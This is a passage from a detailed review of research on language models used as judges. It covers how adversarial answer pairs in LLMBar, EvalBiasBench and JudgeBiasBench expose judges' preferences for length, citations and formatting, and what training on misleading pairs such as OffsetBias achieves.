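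Comparison worked better on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, where GPT-4o agreed with people on 69.4% of pairs when comparing answers and 52.3% when rating each answer alone. Part of that gap may come from the scoring. On MT-Bench, Jeong and colleagues used the judge's rating as it stood, so two answers could easily tie. On LLMBar, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, which rarely produces a tie.

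Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) found a similar difference with another design. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, then had a model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Across four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rewriting reversed about 35% of choices when the judges compared the two answers directly and 9% when they scored each answer separately. The test has no labels showing which answer is better, so some reversals may have been reasonable because the rewriting improved the answer.

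Separate scores may also be steadier because they are less sensitive to differences between answers. When Tripathi and colleagues gave judges pairs in which both answers followed every instruction, the judges gave equal scores to 85 to 93% of the pairs when scoring each answer separately, but called only 2 to 7% ties when comparing the two answers. Equal scores were correct for these pairs, but a judge that rarely sees a difference will also miss real ones.

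### Do these findings hold for current models?

The warning against explanations doesn't apply to models trained to reason before they answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models that can run with reasoning on or off, showing every pair in both orders. The most relevant results are for Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench made up mostly of LLMBar's pairs.

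| Model size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 44.5% | 46.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.6% | 60.1% |
| 4 billion | 60.1% | 78.8% |

Reasoning added almost 19 points to the largest model's score and used less than twice the computing power. The smallest model stayed below chance even with reasoning, so a model needs some ability before reasoning helps it. With reasoning off, the older remedies still worked, but not as well. Written criteria raised the largest model's score to 68.9%, and a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 70.3%.

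Training probably explains the contrast with GPT-4's 4-point loss. GPT-4 wrote a short justification because the prompt asked for one, while Qwen 3's developers had trained it to work through problems. But Jayarao and colleagues tested only small models from one family, and even with reasoning, the largest scored only about as well on these pairs as GPT-4 had two years earlier.

More reasoning may not help every judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mark 600 answers to very hard questions. Reducing reasoning effort from medium to low changed neither accuracy, which averaged 96.5%, nor leniency, the share of errors in which a judge accepted a wrong answer. More detailed prompts also left accuracy almost unchanged but cut leniency by 28.9 points. The judges saw the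 correct answer, which made the task much easier than judging misleading pairs. Their majority vote also decided most of the labels, which raises measured accuracy. The result suggests that low effort is enough to check an answer against a key, but it is weak evidence about spotting an attractive mistake without one.

Warnings about bias are closer to LLMBar's rules. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models on seven biases, with 500 examples of each. For three of the biases, they had a model make wrong answers more attractive and right answers plainer. They tested each judge under three conditions: a standard prompt, a prompt that named the bias and warned against it, and a second pass in which the judge criticised its own verdict for that bias and then decided again. The table gives accuracy under the three conditions, in that order, for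 the four biases that concern surface quality.

| What makes the wrong answer attractive | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4% | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4% | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6% |
| Confident wording | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4% | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2% | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4% | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2% | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6% |
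| Greater length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6% | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8% | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6% |

Warnings helped most with the bias toward citations, where the judges were weakest. They had no measurable effect on the formatting and length biases, where scores differed by only about a point, well within the margin of error. Self-criticism did better on those two, and it improved 20 of the 21 results across all seven biases.

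On the test pairs with citations, Claude Opus 4.6 made 106 mistakes with the standard prompt. The warning corrected 62 of them, and self-criticism corrected 28. When self-criticism failed, the model typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled its verdict unbiased and kept it. The explanations that Jeong and colleagues read also identified faults without changing the verdict.

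Because a developer may not know which bias to name, Yin and colleagues also asked Claude to look for any systematic bias, and concluded that this worked nearly as well. Their results support this conclusion for some biases, but not for the two with the most relevant gains. Accuracy against citations rose by 2.0 points, compared with 5.6 when the bias was named, and accuracy against length rose by 0.8 points, compared with 4.6.

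A larger problem is that the attractive answer in the three new sets is always wrong, as it is in any set made only of misleading pairs. A judge that responded to the warning by rejecting every answer with a citation would score 100% on the citation set. A developer should therefore also test the warning on pairs in which the right answer has the citations.

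## What the pairs have shown about judges

### The first results, in 2023

When Zeng and colleagues ran five language models on LLMBar with a plain prompt, four of them scored similarly on the natural pairs, from 76% to 82%, but ranged from 32% to 61% on the adversarial pairs. GPT-4, the fifth model, scored highest on both sets. Their table also includes SteamSHP, a small model trained to pick between two answers, and two reward models from AlpacaFarm.

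| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5% | 64.2% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 73.1% |
| PaLM2 (Google) | 82.0% | 51.1% | 66.8% | 62.8% | 62.0% | 60.7% |
| Falcon-180B | 76.0% | 44.4% | 45.1% | 56.4% | 44.6% | 47.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 77.0% | 19.0% | 25.5% | 55.3% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| ChatGPT | 79.0% | 17.9% | 29.3% | 43.6% | 37.0% | 32.0% |
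| Reward model, human labels | 70.0% | 38.1% | 30.4% | 51.1% | 32.6% | 38.0% |
| Reward model, AI labels | 68.0% | 17.9% | 20.7% | 59.6% | 26.1% | 31.1% |
| SteamSHP | 63.5% | 23.1% | 26.1% | 37.2% | 38.0% | 31.1% |

Falcon scored higher than LLaMA-2 here mainly because it often picked an answer for its position, which pulls accuracy towards 50%. It gave the same verdict on only 40% of the adversarial pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Of all the adversarial pairs, it got 17% right in both orders, compared with 20% for LLaMA-2.

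The weak judges did worst on Neighbor and, in most cases, best on GPTOut. LLaMA-2 chose the distractor in both orders on 75% of the Neighbor pairs, which shows a consistent preference for the wrong answer. On GPTOut it did so on only 30% of the pairs and was close to guessing. The GPTOut distractors were probably less attractive, since GPT-4 wrote them to be unhelpful.

The two reward models differ mainly in who labelled their training data. On Neighbor, the one trained on language models' verdicts got 27 fewer pairs right than the one trained on people's. Training on those verdicts may have led it to prefer polished answers, but this is a single comparison, and the order reverses on GPTOut.

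Models trained specifically as judges had the same weakness. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that several of them did well on tests resembling their training data but preferred polished wrong answers on LLMBar. Park and colleagues tested one of these judges, Auto-J, which scored 71.0% on the natural pairs and 27.4% on the adversarial ones.

### Better models can score worse

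In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on LLMBar, using a prompt with rules against bias. On the adversarial pairs, o1-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to reason before answering, scored highest at 88.6%. GPT-4o scored 84.5%, Llama 3.1 405B 83.1%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 81.2% and GPT-3.5 36.4%.

Within a family of models, a larger model was not always a better judge.

| Model | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs |
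|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 65.0% | 36.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.0% | 32.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B | 45.5% | 46.9% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 65.5% | 38.6% |
| Tulu 2 70B | 86.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 94.0% | 83.1% |

The smallest Llama 2 and Tulu 2 models scored near chance on both kinds of pair. As Llama 2 grew, it got much better at natural pairs and worse at adversarial ones. Good writing can mislead a judge only if the judge can recognise it, so a model that scores 32% on adversarial pairs may be more capable than one that scores 50%. Tulu 2's adversarial score fell at 13 billion parameters and recovered at 70 billion, presumably because the largest model could also check the answer against the instruction. The filter may have made this drop larger if these models shared ChatGPT's mistakes.

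The gap between weaker and stronger judges can be much smaller on ordinary pairs. GPT-3.5 was 7 points behind GPT-4o on pairs from MT-Bench, compared with 48 points on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Liu and colleagues also ranked 375 combinations of model and prompting method on three ordinary sets and on the adversarial pairs. The rank correlation between any two of the ordinary sets was 0.87 to 0.94, where 1 means the same order. Between the adversarial pairs and each ordinary set, it was only 0.63 to 0.72.

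They also found that most adversarial pairs were of medium difficulty, meaning that about half of the judges got each one right, and they suggest that different judges may fail on different pairs. That may be true, but this evidence doesn't show it, because every pair would also look medium if the stronger half of the judges got every pair right and the weaker half got every pair wrong.

No leading lab appears to have published an LLMBar score for its late-2026 models. *VERA*, from October 2026, still lists GPT-4's scores from 2023 for comparison. Evidence about newer judges therefore has to come from other sets of pairs.

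### Six patterns that mislead judges

LLMBar measures how often a judge fails but doesn't identify what misled it. To find out, Park and colleagues ran six judges, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3, on LLMBar and other test sets. They read the mistakes, guessed at a pattern behind them, and collected or wrote more pairs with that pattern. They accepted the pattern as a bias if the judges consistently did worse on these pairs, and rejected it if most judges did no worse.

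They accepted six.

| Bias | What the judge favours | Example of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The longer answer, whatever its quality | Asked for a quick story using the words "sailors" and "boat", it tells a long tale of treasure and a dragon that contains neither word |
| Concreteness | Citations, figures and technical terms | Asked whether exercise is good for mental health, it cites a 2019 study and says that 200 minutes a week can even cure the symptoms |
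| Empty reference | An answer based on material the user never supplied | Asked to summarise an article that isn't there, it summarises an imaginary one |
| Content continuation | Text that carries on from the user's text | Asked to correct the spelling in the opening of a story, it writes the next paragraph |
| Nested instruction | An answer to a question inside the user's text | Asked to translate "What is the capital of Peru?" into French, it answers "Lima" |
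| Familiar knowledge | Well-known facts and idioms | Asked what "I just kept the ice there" means, it describes someone breaking the ice |

The first two examples are from Park and colleagues' pairs. The ice example is from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), and the other three are invented to fit the definitions. In the ice pair, the speaker was too shy to ease the awkwardness, which is the opposite of what the familiar idiom means.

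Park and colleagues rejected three other patterns: bullet points, words repeated from the instruction, and a friendly tone. One pair that had suggested the friendly tone pattern asked for a list of fruit in alphabetical order. The wrong answer began with "Sure!" and then put "grape" before "apple". Park and colleagues don't report how many extra pairs they used for each test or how large a loss counted as consistent. Later studies have found large effects from formatting, so the team may have dismissed bullet points too early.

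The researchers built EvalBiasBench from the pairs that had confirmed the six biases, editing some and writing new ones. It has 80 pairs: 17 for length, 14 for concreteness, 13 for empty references and 12 for each of the other three biases. Outside the length category, they applied the twofold limit on length they had derived from LLMBar.

| Judge | Length | Concrete-ness | Empty reference | Continu-ation | Nested instruction | Familiar knowledge | All |
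|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 92.9% | 50.0% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.8% | 89.3% | 65.4% | 95.8% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Starling-RM-34B, a reward model | 11.8% | 57.1% | 84.6% | 91.7% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.6% | 60.7% | 30.8% | 87.5% | 33.3% | 45.8% | 45.0% |

GPT-4o did well on everything except empty references, where it was right only half the time. That figure is imprecise because there were only 13 pairs (the 95% interval is about 26% to 74%), but it is far below GPT-4o's other scores. Starling did far better than GPT-4o on empty references and far worse on length, differences that a single total would hide.

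Park and colleagues print seven judges' verdicts on the sailors story. Only the judge they had trained on their own pairs got it right. The other six, including GPT-4o, chose the long story, and two of them justified this by claiming that it used the required words. Searching a paragraph for the word "boat" is easy for any of these models, so they probably had the ability to judge correctly but seem not to have checked.

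### Swayed by polish, or unable to tell?

Most pairs don't allow such a clear diagnosis. In one from Yin and colleagues, the question is what happens if you leave a phone charging past 100%. The right answer is that nothing in particular happens. The wrong answer is that the phone dies, and it cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as having documented this. A judge that picks the wrong answer may have been influenced by the citation, or it may simply have the facts about overcharging wrong.

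A builder can tell the two explanations apart by showing the judge the same false claim with and without the citation, each time against the same correct answer.

| Verdict against the plain wrong answer | Verdict against the polished one | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The judge recognised the error and resisted the polish |
| Right | Wrong | The polish swayed it |
| Wrong | Wrong | It couldn't tell which answer was right, or disagrees with the label |
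| Wrong | Right | Chance, or the polish put it off |

If a judge picks the worse answer because it can't work out the correct one itself, it needs a reference answer, a search tool or a stronger underlying model. A better prompt or more training may be enough when the judge can work out the correct answer but still picks the worse one for its citation.

RM-Bench and *BiasScope* both compared plain and restyled versions of the same answers, and *BiasScope* led to JudgeBench-Pro. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison central to their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, published in March 2026. They treat a verdict as depending on the real quality of the answers, features irrelevant to the task, and the surrounding context. They call it a bias when changing the irrelevant features changes the verdict while quality stays fixed, and an error when the judge misjudges quality itself.

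They argue that familiar knowledge was never a bias by that definition. A judge that accepts the wrong reading of the ice sentence has misunderstood the sentence. The same argument probably applies to empty references, continuations and nested instructions, because in those pairs the attractive feature is also the fault. For example, removing the imaginary summary from the wrong answer would leave no wrong answer. Of the original six, only length and concreteness can be added or removed without changing an answer's main claim.

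JudgeBiasBench covers 12 biases, seven of which concern surface quality. The others concern the order of the answers, remarks placed around them, and the writer's stated gender or race. For each of the seven surface-quality biases, the researchers took 500 pairs from a collection of human preferences. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, removing the biasing feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. In the paper's example of citation bias, an answer cites an invented book, *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy*, to support the claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers dropped those where it no longer agreed with the human label. This left between 291 and 397 pairs for each of the seven.

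The main measure is the flip rate:

flip rate = verdicts that change from right to wrong / verdicts that were right on the original pairs

Dividing by the verdicts that were right at first excludes pairs the judge had already got wrong. The table gives flip rates for seven of the 18 judges and four kinds of polish.

| Judge | Greater length | Formatting | Citations | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
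| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 28.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |

The last two judges are reward models of the same size. Their accuracy on the original pairs was almost identical (83.0% and 83.1%), but across all the biases that apply to reward models, the second model's flip rate was about twice the first's (23.3% against 11.4%). A developer who compared them only on ordinary pairs would have had no reason to prefer the first.

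Zhou and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning before the verdict helps a judge resist bias. Kimi-K2-Instruct doesn't reason at length before answering, yet its overall flip rate of 12.4% is about the same as o4-mini's 12.3% and DeepSeek-R1's 11.8%. The length change also misled it much less often than it misled the other two.

### How many failures come from polish?

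The flip rate counts only changes from right to wrong. Zhou and colleagues also publish the number of changes from wrong to right, so all four outcomes can be calculated. The figures below are shares of all verdicts and cover every bias that applies to the judge, including those unrelated to surface quality.

| Judge | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong both times | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
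| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.0% | 24.1% | 28.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 9.9% | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| o4-mini | 73.2% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.3% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.4% | 9.6% | 8.9% | 8.1% |

For every judge here, roughly half of the failures on the altered pairs were also failures on the original pairs, so the added polish can't have caused them. Some may be differences of taste, since the labels are human preferences and not checked facts.

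The last column shows how often each judge moved from the wrong answer to the right one, which should be rare because the changes were meant to make the wrong answer more attractive. GPT-3.5 seldom did this, and its accuracy fell by 21.5 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved to the right answer almost as often as away from it, so its accuracy fell by only 2.1 points. The Skywork model's accuracy fell by 1.5 points, which isn't statistically significant (p = 0.056). The average gap between its scores for the better and the worse answer also shrank, from 9.15 to 8.54.

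One possible explanation is that almost any change to a pair alters some verdicts, and that this accounts for most of the strong judges' flips. Testing the judges on neutral rewrites, with no added polish, would show how many. The other is that the check by Gemini 2.5 Pro made the altered pairs easier. The check was meant to remove pairs in which the rewriting had reversed the real order of quality, but it also removed any pair in which the polish had fooled Gemini. This is the reverse of adversarial filtering, and it favours judges whose verdicts resemble Gemini's. The check removed more length pairs than any other kind, 209 of 500. For a strong judge, the true effect of polish on these pairs is probably between the net fall and the flip rate.

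Making the better answer shorter or vaguer can also make it worse, so a judge that changes its verdict may be correct. The comparison is cleaner when only the wrong answer changes.

Showing a judge a reference answer is another way to test whether it fails because it doesn't know what a right answer looks like. If that is the reason, the reference should help a lot. When Liu and colleagues gave 25 open models reference answers written by GPT-4o, the models' average accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs rose from 53.5% to 58.0%. The small gain suggests that ignorance wasn't the main problem, which makes sense for pairs built on easy instructions. But GPT-4o's answers are themselves polished and fairly long, so they may have made the worse answer look more like the reference. Plainly written references might have raised accuracy more.

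### What newer judges still get wrong

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 judges on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. The pairs weren't designed to mislead, and the labels are people's preferences, with ties allowed. The results can therefore show whether judges favour a feature more than people do, but not whether a judge chose a wrong answer because of its polish. The benchmark was published in November 2026 and includes newer models than most of the earlier work.

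Judges' sensitivity to the order of the answers has shrunk most. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict in both orders 83 to 87% of the time, and none strongly favoured either position. Small models still strongly favour one position. Qwen2.5-7B kept its verdict when the order was swapped in 31% of comparisons and chose whichever answer came first in 46%.

Judges still chose the longer answer more often than people did, in 64.9% of comparisons against 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer answer equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. This fits the ratio that Park and colleagues found on LLMBar, using different judges and a different kind of pair. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that longer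 answers also differ in content, so length itself may not be the cause.

Formatting still strongly influences judges when nothing else separates the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared plain prose with the same content in markdown, using headings, bold type and lists. Four of five judges strongly preferred the markdown version, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. These judges weren't choosing wrong answers, since the content was the same, and on Yin and colleagues' pairs, professional formatting rarely led Claude Opus 4.6 to choose a wrong answer. Formatting seems to work mainly as a tie-breaker for a strong judge, but that can still distort a leaderboard, where many comparisons are between answers of nearly equal quality.

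The effect of citations is harder to assess. Citations changed only 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts in JudgeBiasBench, yet invented citations misled the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on about a fifth of Yin and colleagues' pairs. The difference may come from the pairs rather than from newer models being easier to mislead. Some of Yin and colleagues' questions concern popular misconceptions, such as whether hair and nails keep growing after death, and a citation may be more persuasive when the claim already sounds familiar. JudgeBiasBench had also discarded the pairs in which a citation misled Gemini.

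Strong judges also tend to fail on the same comparisons. In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, and on 8.9% of comparisons all five gave the same verdict, which differed from the human label. In more than half of those cases, the person had called a tie and the judges had picked a winner. A majority vote of the five did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

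The judges' explanations don't make a bad verdict easy to spot either. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read explanations without seeing the answers and say which answer each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, readers thought 87% of the explanations favoured the judge's choice and 2% favoured the labelled choice. An explanation can mention a fault in the chosen answer, as many did in Jeong and colleagues' sample, and still favour that answer overall.

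### Are people misled too?

LLMBar's co-authors reached 95% agreement on its adversarial pairs, which suggests that people who know what to look for judge such pairs well. Less careful readers are more easily misled. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared crowd workers, experts and GPT-4 on answers with deliberate flaws. All three tended to prefer longer answers, GPT-4 most and the experts least. Crowd workers gave models similar ratings whether or not the answers contained factual errors, which suggests that they rarely checked facts. GPT-4 noticed errors more often, but not consistently.

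Other kinds of polish affect people too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and AI judges, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites the same work as evidence that people overlook misinformation. But the size of the effect can differ greatly between people and AI judges. On 30 of the pairs with identical content in *Judging the Judges*, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time. Two people and 30 pairs are too few to estimate the human rate precisely, but the gap between people and the most extreme AI judge is too large to attribute to chance.

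The evidence on confident wording conflicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites a study in which AI judges marked down answers that expressed uncertainty and people didn't. The human raters in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* preferred assertive answers. Both results could be true if people tolerate an honest "probably" but still respond to an assertive style. Giving people and AI judges the same wrong answers, each in a plain and a confident version, and asking them to apply the same criterion would show how far they share the weakness.

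## Training judges on such pairs, and what a high score predicts

Misleading pairs can be used to train judges as well as test them. In ordinary preference data, the better answer usually looks better too, so a judge can learn to choose by appearance. Adding pairs in which the better answer looks worse should weaken that tendency. But the judge may instead learn to recognize the particular method used to build those pairs, and a high score on a test built the same way would then be weak evidence of better judgment.

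### The OffsetBias experiment

Park and colleagues trained two versions of a judge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. One version was trained on about 268,000 ordinary examples, of which about 72,000 compared two answers and the rest rated a single answer. The other was trained on the same examples plus the 8,504 misleading pairs in OffsetBias. The table shows each version's accuracy on LLMBar.

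| Part of LLMBar | Before training | Ordinary data | Ordinary data and OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 75.0% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Neighbor | 32.1% | 64.2% | 81.0% |
| GPTInst | 44.0% | 73.4% | 91.8% |
| GPTOut | 55.3% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| Manual | 47.8% | 57.6% | 71.7% |
| Adversarial average | 44.8% | 63.7% | 76.3% |

The ordinary data raised the adversarial average by 19 points, more than the 12.6 points that OffsetBias added. One reason may be that most of the training prompts included LLMBar's rules, which trained the judge to apply LLMBar's criterion.

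Training on OffsetBias gave the judge 103 more correct verdicts out of 838, counting both answer orders. Of these, 79 were on Neighbor and GPTInst, where the worse answer responds to a similar but different instruction. The worse answers in OffsetBias's 3,062 off-topic pairs do the same. The judge also gained 13 verdicts out of 92 on the hand-written Manual pairs, so the improvement was not limited to pairs of that kind. It gained only one verdict on GPTOut, which is surprising because the other 5,442 OffsetBias pairs contain planted errors, and the prompts used to create them borrow much of GPTOut's wording. GPTOut's disputable labels may have limited the gain.

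Park and colleagues also tested the pairs on a reward model. Training a finished reward model further can make it forget what it has learned, so they trained a second one on OffsetBias and part of the original data, then merged the two models' weights. On RewardBench's Chat Hard, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, a gain of 71 pairs out of 456. Chat Hard consists mostly of LLMBar's pairs, so this gain does not independently confirm the first result. On the easier Chat part, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 97.2%, a loss of eight pairs out of 358. The original model had missed only two, so the loss is unlikely to be chance.

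### What each kind of pair taught

Park and colleagues retrained the judge, leaving out one kind of pair at a time, to separate the effects of the two kinds. They tested it on LLMBar, MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment, a set of 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The first row below is calculated from their results on the separate parts of each benchmark.

| Training data | LLMBar | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
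|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 69.1% | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| With off-topic pairs | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |
| With erroneous-answer pairs | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| With both | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |

Adding only the off-topic pairs raised LLMBar accuracy by 8.5 points but hardly changed the other two scores. Removing them from the full set cut LLMBar accuracy from 81.4% to 67.2%, slightly below that of the judge trained without any misleading pairs. The pairs don't seem to have made the judge better at comparing answers in general, since the benefit appeared almost entirely on LLMBar, where more than half of the distractors answer a neighbour instruction. Park and colleagues also attribute the effect to the pairs' similarity to GPTInst.

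The flat scores are consistent with a narrow but useful skill as well as with a learned trick. The answers in MT-Bench were all attempts to answer the question, so they may seldom be off topic. A judge that had really learned to check relevance would then have little chance to use that skill.

The erroneous-answer pairs are better evidence for this kind of training. Training on them alone raised accuracy by about 4 points on both HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, and removing them from the full set lowered all three scores. Neither benchmark uses planted errors, so what the judge learned seems to carry over to pairs without them. The gain on HHH-Alignment amounts to only about nine pairs, but MT-Bench is much larger. There were also more erroneous-answer pairs than off-topic ones, which may explain part of their wider effect.

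### Training on neighbour instructions

Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024), found a similar pattern with a weaker judge. They applied LLMBar's search formula to existing training data and used the borrowed answers as worse answers, with no new labelling. The accuracy of their judge, based on the model Vicuna-7B, rose from 25.0% to 61.6% on Neighbor, from 23.9% to 64.1% on GPTInst, and by less than 7 points on Manual. It fell by about 6 points on GPTOut and 1.5 points on the natural pairs, but each drop reflects only a few verdicts.

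The gain on GPTInst matters because a model wrote the neighbours there, whereas Zhou and colleagues found theirs by searching. The judge had learned something that applies to both methods, but little that helped with hand-written distractors.

They also tried to make the worse answers more attractive by training a classifier to recognise good surface quality without seeing the instruction, then using it to choose among answers to similar instructions. The judge's average over the five parts of LLMBar fell from 54.8% to 47.1%. One possible reason is that the most polished answer in the pool belonged to a less similar instruction, which would make the pair easier to judge. For training, the similarity of the two instructions may matter more than how polished the worse answer is.

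Wang and colleagues went further and trained a judge without any human preference labels. They took 20,582 instructions that called for reasoning from real conversations with chatbots. For each, one model wrote an ordinary answer, an altered instruction and a good answer to the altered instruction. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct in rounds:

1. A model judges each pair 15 times, explaining its verdict each time. In the first round this is the model that wrote the answers, and in later rounds it is the latest version of the judge.
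2. The researchers keep one explanation that reaches the right verdict, and drop the pair if there is none.
3. They train the original Llama model on the explanations they kept, which produces the judge for the next round.

| Test | Before training | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 58.9% | 69.0% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench, Chat | 97.6% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
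| RewardBench, Safety | 69.2% | 85.7% | 91.5% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 78.5% | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MT-Bench | 77.8% | 79.0% | 78.9% |

As with the off-topic pairs, accuracy rose sharply on Chat Hard and barely changed on MT-Bench. But two other results suggest the judge learned more than how to recognise the way the pairs were built. It gained 22 points on Safety, which is largely about whether a model should refuse a request. And when Wang and colleagues built pairs the same way from programming instructions, one round of training lowered Chat Hard accuracy to 55.9%, compared with 70.6% for the reasoning instructions. If recognising the construction were enough, the programming pairs should have helped too, unless the construction looks very different in code.

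One model wrote both answers, so the judge could not have improved by learning to distrust a stronger model's style. OffsetBias doesn't rule this out, because GPT-4 wrote most of its worse answers.

### Why a small reward model does so well on Focus

Training data also has a large effect on scores for Focus, the part of RewardBench 2 whose distractors answer slightly different questions. Malik and colleagues report that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a small reward model, scores 98.4% on Focus, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable general model, scores 80.5%. On mathematics, Gemini scores higher, at 89.8% compared with 77.6% for the reward model.

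Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models on two collections. The Tulu collection has about 270,000 comparisons that GPT-4o labelled, and the Skywork collection has about 80,000 from several public sources. The table gives results for the best reward model from each combination.

| Starting model | Focus, Tulu data | Focus, Skywork data | Factuality, Tulu data | Factuality, Skywork data |
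|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 71.3% | 93.7% | 74.3% | 62.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 72.3% | 89.3% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 76.2% | 92.3% | 75.4% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 76.0% | 83.4% | 69.1% | 60.6% |

The Skywork data gave better results on Focus with every starting model, and worse results on factuality. A larger model did not make up for the difference. With Tulu data, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 63.2% on Focus, lower than the 8-billion-parameter version.

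The Skywork collection includes all 8,504 OffsetBias pairs, which make up about a tenth of it (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024, *Skywork-Reward*). The off-topic pairs alone make up about 4% of the collection. They rest on the same idea as Focus distractors, so they are an obvious possible cause of the high scores.

The evidence is circumstantial, though. Liu and colleagues compared their Skywork collection, which includes OffsetBias, with a collection of 700,000 pairs that does not. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 87.3% accuracy on Chat Hard when trained on the Skywork data and 67.3% when trained on the larger collection. But the two collections differ in almost every other source too, and the paper reports no run with only OffsetBias removed. Such a run would take little compute and would settle the question.

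Shared prompts are a less likely explanation. RewardBench's maintainers told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with the benchmark, which takes some of its instructions from common sources such as Alpaca. After Liu and colleagues removed the pairs with those prompts, Chat Hard accuracy rose by 1.1 points for the smaller Skywork model and fell by 1.5 for the larger. Focus uses mostly unpublished prompts, so overlap is even less likely there.

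The 98.4% score is from a later Skywork model, and the 2024 collection doesn't prove what that model trained on. But the 2024 reward model of the same size, which did train on OffsetBias, already scored 96.2%, so a few thousand examples may be enough to teach a reward model to check relevance. Gemini 2.5 Pro received only a general request to pick or rate the answers, so it may have given more credit to their other merits. Its lower score on Focus is poor evidence that it is a worse judge overall.

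### Learning to distrust good writing

Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples such as OffsetBias introduces an opposite bias, and advise using it only alongside other preference data. The rejected answers in OffsetBias tend to be longer than the preferred ones, the reverse of most training collections. GPT-4 wrote 7,460 of the 8,504 rejected answers, and Park and colleagues suggest that learning to reject GPT-4's habits may be part of why the training worked. However, accuracy rose on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 is one of six competing models and a strong tendency to reject its habits would probably have lowered accuracy.

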